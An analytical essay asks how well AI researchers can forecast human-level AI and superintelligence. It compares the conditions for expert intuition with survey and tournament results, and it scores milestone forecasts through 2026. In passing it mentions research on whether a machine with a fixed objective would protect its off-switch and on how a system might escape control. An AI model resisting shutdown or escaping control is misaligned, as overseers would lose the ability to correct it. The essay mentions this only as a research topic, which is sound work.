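Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the mistakes of intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein had spent much of his studying the intuitions of firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The situation must contain cues that reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have had long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can tell that a baby is developing a dangerous infection before the blood test comes back positive, because early signs exist and the nurses have seen many sick babies. A trader who guesses the future price of a share does not meet the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful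 public clue.

Few professions are equally good at all their tasks. Auditors may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Experts often fail to notice when they have moved to a task they are less good at, because their confidence does not drop. As a psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt sure after the training school's statistics had shown that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

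AI researchers face the same divide when they turn from judging a new training method to dating superintelligence.

| Condition | Will this training method work? | When will superintelligence arrive? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated cases | Many experiments in a career | None so far |
| Quick feedback | Often hours or weeks, as a measured score | Perhaps decades |
| Stable patterns | Fairly stable within one family of methods | The field has changed its methods several times |
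| Separable parts | Researchers can change one ingredient and run the test again | Partly separable, but nobody knows whether the list of parts is complete |
| Agreed outcome | A test fixed in advance | People dispute what would count |

The left-hand column slightly overstates the researchers' expertise. The largest training runs are so expensive that few people ever see many of them, and a method that works on a small model can do worse than expected on a large one. Some questions also fall between the two columns, such as a forecast of next year's score on a standard test, so a researcher's skill probably fades gradually as questions become vaguer and concern the more distant future.

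Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, but researchers who build a model to predict when superintelligence will arrive still have to use their own judgement for its most important numbers. Formulas do often beat experts where the cues are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies in which mechanical predictions were clearly better than human ones in 63 and worse in only eight. But such a formula needs a large body of similar cases and a measurable outcome, and researchers have neither for superintelligence, as banks do for loan defaults.

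### Why dates are an especially bad task

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala applied this research to predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They set out ten pairs of task properties that go with good and bad expert performance. The only one that clearly favoured people predicting when human-level AI would arrive was that everybody expects them to make errors. Feedback mattered most, and most forecasters would never get any. Armstrong and Sotala thought their later check of 95 past predictions supported this argument. Their conclusion is hard to attribute to a wish to dismiss superintelligence, because Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Sotala at MIRI, and few organisations took the subject more seriously.

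They also argued that if people with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the training cannot be producing those conclusions, and we should discount it. This goes a little too far. Two researchers who give dates thirty years apart cannot both be right, but both may have good reason to reject a claim that a layman finds plausible, such as that a particular product is already as intelligent as a person.

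Armstrong and Sotala make a more useful distinction between grind and insight. Grind is progress that comes from a lot of work and money, and people predict it tolerably well. Video games, for example, come out late but seldom extremely late. Insight is a new idea that opens up a field, and nobody knows how to predict when one will come. Many forecasters had argued that human-level AI would arrive when computers matched the brain in some quantity such as operations per second. That argument treats the whole problem as grind, so it works only if the forecaster has shown that no further insight is necessary, which most had not tried to do.

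Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a major problem, because they know how hard insight is to predict. Predicting when AI would arrive was harder still, because nobody could say which insights it would need, whereas mathematicians at least knew what they had to prove. Forecasters would be in a slightly better position if any one of several insights were enough, but Armstrong and Sotala wanted good grounds for assuming so.

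Experts can still improve their chances of being right by splitting the question up, fitting models to whatever data exist and making interim predictions that somebody can check. Armstrong and Sotala did not tell them to stop making predictions. Researchers are in a better position to do this work now because they have general-purpose systems to experiment on. In 2012, human-level AI was, as Armstrong and Sotala put it, a hypothetical machine of which people had only the haziest impression. Armstrong and Sotala did not prefer the forecasts of non-experts either, since we have no reason to trust those in the first place. They suggested asking whether a prediction would seem as convincing if it came from the Archbishop of Canterbury.

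### Politics, money and distance

Even a perfect understanding of algorithms would not be enough to predict when HLMI will arrive. HLMI requires machines that do every task more cheaply than workers, so its arrival also depends on wages, the price of electricity and chips, whether investors keep paying, and whether governments subsidise or restrict the work. These are economic and political questions, which even specialists forecast badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent some 15 years collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events, and found them no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task itself, and ask what anyone could have predicted about the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had all been female.

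Technology sometimes develops more predictably than politics. Armstrong and Sotala call Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, a wildly successful prediction, and they judged that it needed little more than a market economy and no major catastrophe to hold. Extrapolating computing power is therefore more reliable than predicting what a legislature will do about it, but predicting the date of superintelligence requires both.

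Researchers also stand to gain from what they predict. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a paper by a team at University College London, urges scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology while holding a financial or political stake in it. In AI, different stakes favour different predictions. A founder raising money benefits if investors think AGI is near, and a company facing regulation benefits if legislators think the dangers are remote. A safety researcher's grants depend on the dangers being real, while a professor who has called it all hype for ten years has a reputation to protect. Among the researchers O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed in 2024, those in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much about AI's risks. Their salaries may influence their views, but people who worry less may also be more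 willing to take those jobs. Either way, a stake is a reason to examine someone's argument closely, but it isn't evidence that the opposite conclusion is true.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who had studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, proposed in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people who produce knowledge about a technology are fairly uncertain about it because they see the weak points in that knowledge. In his account, uncertainty is lowest one step away, among people who are committed to the technology and rely on results they did not produce themselves. These people are the trough on a graph of uncertainty against distance. Uncertainty rises again among people who distrust the institutions behind the technology or favour a rival to it.

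If AI follows this pattern, the most certain people will be executives, investors and enthusiasts, so it counts against them more than against researchers. It also gives us a reason to respect researchers who admit they don't know. But it is a problem for any researcher who sounds sure about superintelligence. Nobody has built one, so nobody has first-hand knowledge of building it, and a specialist in present models is at best one step removed from that knowledge.

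There is little evidence that AI does follow the pattern. O'Donovan and colleagues say that their survey of more than 4,000 researchers supports it, because opinion varied much more than the public debate suggests. But opinion could vary just as much if each researcher were completely certain of a different view, so the result doesn't show that they are uncertain. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, also found that the people who build a model are sometimes worse than its users at spotting its faults, which suggests that working closely on something can produce attachment to it as well as doubt.

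### Brooks on how predictions go wrong

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected bad arguments in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He wrote that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They imagine future machines as a kind of magic, with no limits that anybody could argue about. They use words such as "learn" for abilities that have little in common, and they extend exponential curves past the point where the growth stops.

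They also mistake performance for competence. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee can usually also say whether a frisbee is edible. Observers assumed the same of image-labelling programs, which at the time could not answer such questions. The example is out of date because current models answer them easily, but the warning still applies to any machine whose strengths are unlike a person's.

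The error most relevant to researchers is overestimating how quickly new technology will be deployed. In a passage reproduced in Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks complains that many AI researchers "imagine that the world is already digital" and that a new system would therefore change factories and supply chains almost at once. He thought nearly all innovations in robotics and AI take far longer to spread than people inside or outside the field expect. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) quotes his test of one forecast that robots would soon take over a category of manual work. He found no robots already doing the work and no realistic demonstrations of it. A researcher who has seen many inventions succeed in the laboratory may have seen very few reach a factory.

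Brooks also concluded that mistaken predictions cause fear of "things that are not going to happen", including the singularity and an AI with values unlike ours that tries to destroy us. His list does not show that these things won't happen, because people can argue badly for a prediction that is true. In ruling them out, he was an AI researcher making an unqualified long-range forecast.

Brooks did at least do what the psychologists recommend. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions with dates running to 2050 and promised to grade them in public every New Year's Day, as he explains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023). This creates some of the feedback that the task lacks, but the feedback comes soonest for self-driving cars and latest for the things people fear most. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a later list of things that Brooks says the world is "not on the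 verge of", including the end of coding as a job and the replacement of scientists by AI programs. Programming and science both survive as jobs. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research, so a reader who took the list to mean that little was about to change would have been misled.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on extinction probabilities

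In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more narrowly that a government which restricts people's freedom because of a probability owes them an explanation of where the number came from. They see only three possible sources, and think each fails for extinction by AI.

A forecaster could estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by counting similar cases, as a car insurer does, but there are none. The forecaster could also derive it from a theory, which works for asteroids because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Russell's comparison with an asteroid therefore uses the one extinction risk that, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, can be calculated properly. The remaining option is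 a subjective probability, which they regard as a guess expressed as a number. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament on existential risk. A quarter of the AI experts gave a probability of at least 12% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, people who had been among the most accurate on mostly short-term questions, was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

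Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records would not settle such a disagreement. Two forecasters predict different sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always gives the true probability. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates every risk rarer than that. This affects only one event in a hundred, and the penalty on each is about a hundredth of a point under the logarithmic score, a common scoring rule, so their average scores differ by about one ten-thousandth of a point. Luck moves the scores by much more, and it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead.

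The figure is so large because the thought experiment mixes a few rare events with many ordinary ones. Testing the forecasters on rare events alone would reveal exaggeration much sooner. If a person gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none of them happens, those estimates are probably too high, because if they were right, the chance of seeing no disasters would be only 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Exaggerating small risks is therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. But they are still right that being accurate about 300 floods and bank failures is weak evidence that somebody is accurate about superintelligence.

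They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people often go into AI believing it can change the world and then work among colleagues who believe the same. In a footnote they grant that there are reasons the estimates might be too low, but they set those aside on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule about coercion, but it would be a mistake to estimate the size of the risk this way, since it means looking for errors in only one direction.

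They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such a policy should also be adequate if the risk is high, but they say much less about that. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That is a prediction about the same unprecedented event, and it too lacks similar cases to support it.

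Narayanan and Kapoor's argument leaves room for much of the work researchers might have a duty to do, and this matters most here. The two do not object to academic forecasting, and they think forecasts may help companies make their own decisions. They welcome predictions of milestones, such as economic effects, on which forecasters can build a track record. An AI researcher can spend a month working out how a system might escape control without restricting anyone's freedom or owing the public an estimate of how likely that is.

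### Testing the argument

If AI researchers cannot forecast superintelligence, their predictions that it will not arrive are unreliable too. The AAAI panel wanted to tell the public that a large-scale loss of control was unlikely, and Ng said that dangerous AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Both were long-range judgements by AI researchers, and they meet the conditions for reliable expertise no better than Good's 1978 guess did.

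Doubt about researchers' ability to predict weakens reassurance more than it weakens concern. The philosopher Huw Price wrote *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) because he thought well-qualified people in the debate about AI were forgetting that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million and would certainly prevent a $100 trillion disaster. It is worth buying unless the chance of the disaster is below one in a million. A researcher can justify some concern by showing that the chance is not tiny, but to justify ignoring the problem, somebody has to vouch for a chance below one in a million, which takes far more skill at prediction than anyone in this debate has shown.

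The rule can also justify too much, because it would support precautions against every catastrophe whose harm anyone can imagine and estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which even a minute chance of infinite loss outweighs everything else. The example avoids this problem only because the precaution requires little sacrifice and is certain to work. Real precautions against superintelligence are not certain to work, and stopping development would require a substantial sacrifice. So Price's rule makes a good case for research into the danger and a much weaker one for drastic measures.

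These objections hardly apply to conditional anticipation. Armstrong and Sotala classified claims of the form "if A, then B" separately from dates and left them for later work. Such claims can still be wrong, and the conditions for expertise help to show where. Researchers can study whether a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to protect its off-switch by using mathematics and experiments on existing systems, which give quick feedback. Predicting what a society would do with such machines is as hard for them as any other political forecast. Brooks's complaint about Hollywood scenarios is good advice on how to do conditional anticipation, but no reason to avoid it. He accuses people of imagining that one astonishing machine arrives in an otherwise unchanged world, when in reality people would have had years of lesser machines to learn from.

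Kahneman and Klein even recommend a version of it. In a "premortem", a team about to start a project imagines that the project has ended in disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. Nobody has to estimate how likely the disaster is. The method relies on the team's knowledge of its own plan, which is the kind of knowledge AI researchers have. It also helps colleagues voice doubts that an organisation tends to suppress once it has committed to a plan.

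Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's case and has led several large surveys of AI researchers, also defends their guesses about the future. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, she writes that governments have no alternative to guessing, because a decision to rush or regulate a technology is a bet on how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is in charge. She does not consider the forecasts highly reliable, and would rather they prompt a proper investigation than have anyone act on the exact numbers.

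She is right that somebody has to guess, but that doesn't show it should be AI researchers, and whether they are well informed about this question is what's in dispute. Her other argument is better. People used to say that nobody who worked in AI was worried about existential risk, and the public could take comfort from that. Once many researchers say they are worried, the public loses that comfort, even if none of them can predict anything. Researchers can report the state of opinion in their field without any skill at forecasting.

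### Who would do better?

Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts, because past research has found that people trained to combine information and resist bias outperform specialists. But superforecasters have earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that an excellent record on elections would be no reason to believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year. They think, too, that worry about AI may draw people into forecasting.

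Economists and political scientists know more than AI researchers about how technologies spread and how governments react. But they cannot judge whether a new method will keep improving, and Tetlock's results give little reason to trust their long-range forecasts. The heads of AI companies can see unreleased systems and spending plans that outsiders have not seen, but they have the most money at stake, and on MacKenzie's account people in their position are more confident than their knowledge justifies. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, accepts that the famous physicists and entrepreneurs whose warnings were widely reported after 2014 are distinguished in their own fields, but questions their knowledge of AI.

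In the 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters argued for months and were offered money for persuading the other side, but few changed their minds. In a follow-up study, the organisers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

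## How forecasts by AI researchers have turned out

If the psychologists are right, AI researchers should be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive and much better at predicting AI systems' test scores a year ahead. Enough forecasts have now reached their target dates to check this, though nearly all of them concern machines well short of superintelligence.

### Sixty years of dates

Armstrong and Sotala worked from a database of 257 predictions about AI, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected from publications going back to 1950. Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He used the middle of a range, or the year by which the predictor gave a 50% chance. Some people had predicted superintelligence or something slightly less than human-level AI, and he did not adjust their dates because there were about as many of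 one as the other. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or a deadline.

The 62 expert predictions covered almost every possibility, and two experts' dates were often fifty years apart. But 21 of the 62 (34%) placed human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction was made, as did 13 of the 33 predictions by non-experts (39%). One explanation is that a date about twenty years away makes the work sound relevant, with little danger that anybody will prove the predictor wrong before retirement. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

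By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI, and most of these predictions had placed it about the same number of years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nothing in the data suggested experts added any value. They were right that training in the field had not brought people's dates closer together. But the 15 failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because only early dates had passed. All of those were bound to fail as long as nobody had built human-level AI, while a prediction of 2080 could not yet be wrong. Predictions can also cluster around the correct number of years. A 2010 prediction that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away meant 2026 to 2035, which no longer seems unreasonable.

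### The same questions in 2016 and 2022

Forecasts of smaller achievements make a fairer test, because they can be checked sooner and the achievements can arrive earlier or later than predicted. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. In 2022 they asked a mostly new group the same questions. The essayist and psychiatrist Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023.

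The 2016 group did well. By Alexander's count, six milestones came earlier than the median forecast and six later. The researchers expected AI to play poker at the level of a World Series winner in 2019 and to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and they were right to the year about both. Only one outcome fell outside their stated range. They had been 90% sure that AI would by then beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, but it had not.

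The true score is probably a little less even. In Alexander's own table, at least seven milestones missed their median date. He also counts two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as achieved when grading the 2016 group and as not achieved when grading the 2022 group. Reasonable judges will differ on when a machine first transcribes speech as well as a person does. Still, the forecasts erred in both directions, and most of the errors were small.

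The 2022 group forecast badly. Nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast, and none came on time or later. Eight of the nine came before the year by which respondents had given them even a 10% chance of happening. Some had happened before Grace sent out the survey. The program Pluribus beat human players at Texas hold 'em in 2019, including a World Series of Poker champion, but respondents in 2022 expected this to take until 2027. They expected AI to write simple Python code by 2025, although it had already done so in 2021.

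The wording of the question may partly explain these answers, since people asked when AI will do something tend to assume that it hasn't yet. But the respondents did no better on five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years. The task they expected soonest was again Angry Birds, and the order in which they expected milestones to be reached had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

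Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable without thinking about the calendar year. "About six years" suits a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, whenever the question is asked. A researcher who says it in 2016 is naming 2022, and one who says it in 2022 is naming 2028. If the machine arrives in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although both researchers followed the same rule. The extreme version is Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always thirty years away. Between the two surveys, the median date would have slipped by six years if everybody had kept to the same number of years, and would have moved only in response to news if everybody had kept to the same date. It slipped by three years, halfway between six years and no change.

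Alexander's figures contain another sign of this habit. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away. In 2022, 16 were exactly five years away and six more were exactly ten. People who answer in round numbers mean something like "fairly soon" or "not soon", and the median of such answers is no more precise than the answers.

The hypothesis does not fit all the survey results. A fixed distance would have moved the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2067 in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that it moved to 2060 instead. In their 2023 survey it dropped to 2047, and dates for the 32 milestones moved a year earlier on average, when a fixed distance would have made them a year later. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Unlike a poker program,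 it was an event that everybody heard about, and researchers evidently do revise their dates after such events.

The forecasting website Metaculus also scores every prediction its volunteers make. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, in which the volunteers beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points overall but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. AI may be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site may choose harder questions about it. The volunteers' long-range forecasts were unstable. Their forecast date for a modest version of general AI fell by about twenty years after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3, then rose by about fifteen for no clear reason. In spring 2022 it fell further than before, in response to papers that mostly confirmed what people already believed.

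### The mathematics milestones

The outcomes up to 2023 in the table come from Alexander, who stopped counting in June of that year. As of December 2026, all but four of the median dates forecast in 2016 have arrived. The remaining four are for the tasks that the 2016 group thought hardest: deciphering an unknown language, writing a best-selling novel, matching the top competitors in the Putnam (a mathematics contest for university students) and proving theorems good enough for a leading journal. AI has already reached the Putnam milestone and at least most of the one on theorems.

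| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by June 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as people do | 2021 | 2027 | Not by June 2023 |
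| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for a leading journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026, on a generous reading |

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were proving conjectures that professional mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the Putnam, a student contest, was no longer much of an obstacle. The 2016 group's forecast for the Putnam was about 25 years too late. The 2022 group's was nearly right, the best result in an otherwise poor record. For proving theorems, the 2016 group's forecast was 40 years too late. The 2022 group's date was 29 years earlier but still 11 years too late. On a strict reading, the theorem milestone might not count as met yet, because its full wording requires a system that works "routinely and autonomously" and also thinks up the theorems itself.

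Laundry, by contrast, has taken longer than the researchers expected. In 2016 they predicted that a machine would be able to do it as well as a person in five or six years, but in 2023 none could. So they were wrong about which tasks were hard as well as about the general speed of progress.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a harder question, about when an AI given a list of long-unsolved problems, such as the seven Millennium Prize problems, would "solve one without more input from humans". They show the answer only in a chart, where the milestone comes just after HLMI, so the median date was apparently 2047 or later. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a result that nobody could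 date. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language used to check the proof by computer, certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

The proof does not quite fit the wording of the survey, because it had human input. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But even if an entirely unaided proof took another ten years, the date forecast in 2023 would still be about ten years too late.

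The Forecasting Research Institute put a looser question to a panel of experts in August and September 2025, asking for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median expert's answers as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Alpöge's proof is plainly the kind of event the institute had in mind, and human guidance doesn't disqualify it.

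Some panelists gave low probabilities partly because of how the prize is awarded. Several pointed out that at least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and that the only award so far took more than seven. Others underestimated AI, including one expert who wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematics of this kind at all. Many of those who gave high probabilities relied on the head of DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. That timing was nearly right, although another company solved a different problem.

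Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has the strictest wording, requiring an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. That forecast is still open, and may stay open for some time even if everyone accepts the proof.

One surprise doesn't show that the panel's 10% was too low, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. To tell whether the panel's probabilities tend to be too low, we need many forecasts by the same people.

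### The tournament of 2022

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament answered questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, by Williams's count. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have known answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these with the forecasts.

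The participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. Three of the questions were about the scores language models would reach on well-known tests, and a fourth was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. On average, the experts had given the actual outcomes a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters had given them 9.7%. For the Olympiad, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

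The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for superforecasters. But they may have done better only because experts tend to be optimistic about technology, and optimistic forecasts are more accurate when a field is moving quickly. On clean energy, the same optimism made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

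Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and the small differences could easily be due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the present trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that change slowly.

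Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not beat the trend. Combining forecasts cancels errors that point in different directions, so it helps much less when most people err in the same direction, as they did on the AI questions.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI at 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. Accuracy on short-range questions gave no reason to prefer either view, because its correlation with beliefs about the long-run risks was close to zero for every risk the organisers checked. They could have missed a weak relationship, since there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, and the participants differed little in accuracy. But the tournament does not at present show whether good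 forecasters are worried about AI.

Long-range forecasts can turn out to be inconsistent before their dates arrive. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a survey that participants filled in after the tournament. They estimated the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the organisers defined as growth of more than 15% in the world economy in one year. They also estimated the chance of the same growth by 2100, without the label. The median AI expert gave 15% for 2070 and 5% for 2100. These answers are inconsistent, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8% for 2070 and 3% for 2100.

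Members of the public are even less consistent. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold, depending on whether they had first seen the odds of some other rare events. More practiced forecasters may be less affected, but the result is still a reason not to make much of the difference between 0.38% and, say, 1%.

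### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel that answers new sets of questions every few weeks. The panel began with 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and the institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, so their forecasts don't test AI researchers alone.

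Two of the survey's short-range forecasts have already proved too cautious, or nearly so. At the end of 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing. The test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them.

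In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts to forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI could complete four times out of five, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The panel's best-known result was first reported incorrectly. The institute had described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI, and reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid one. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, not how likely each scenario was. An expert who is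 99% sure that 30% of the panel will choose "slow" gives the same answer, 30%, as one who is only 51% sure. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The essay had first objected that the slow scenario was already close to human-level AI and that panelists could not choose anything slower. One of the report's authors replied that panelists had to pick the best match, so "slow" also covered any slower progress, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. A low starting point could still have influenced the answers less than this one did. But the scenario now looks less ambitious than it did in 2025. In it, AI systems rarely produce novel solutions to difficult problems, and scientific breakthroughs come almost entirely from human-run laboratories. AI had gone beyond that four years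 early, at least in mathematics, but it had not done the same for the scenario's household robots.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives the panel's latest dates. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

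The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that AGI comes this century, a condition that is easily left out when the date is reported. They put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to be 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the date lies somewhere between those years. Medians from different questions do not combine exactly, but the panel clearly expected AGI later than the headline date of 2050.

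### Enthusiasts and next year's scores

The 421 forecasters who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 had quite different expectations. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The research group Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what happened.

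| At the end of 2025 | Level at the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning tasks (human experts' level = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software problems solved | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Professional cybersecurity contest tasks solved | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks done on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Extremely hard mathematics problems solved | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
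| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were good at predicting test scores. Two of their five median forecasts were almost exactly right, and only the one for cybersecurity was badly wrong. They were worse at predicting events in the wider world. OpenAI raised its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which the median forecaster had thought only 30% likely. The forecasters also expected the public to worry about technology far more than it did.

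The error about revenue is the most surprising, because the respondents were among the people most bullish about AI. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure, since the companies' revenue was actually about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew nearly fivefold. Brooks thought that people in AI overestimate how fast their inventions spread. This group should have been especially prone to that error, yet it underestimated how fast customers would pay, although selling subscriptions is much easier than installing robots in factories.

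Epoch AI also compared those who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to mean anything.

### From next year's scores to superintelligence

A forecasting record can help decide between two views of superintelligence only if they imply different results for the period it covers. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who has argued that human-level AI is probably close, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. They disagree largely about how far rising test scores show progress towards machines that can do everything. They could therefore make the same correct forecast of next year's scores and learn nothing about which of them is right about human-level AI.

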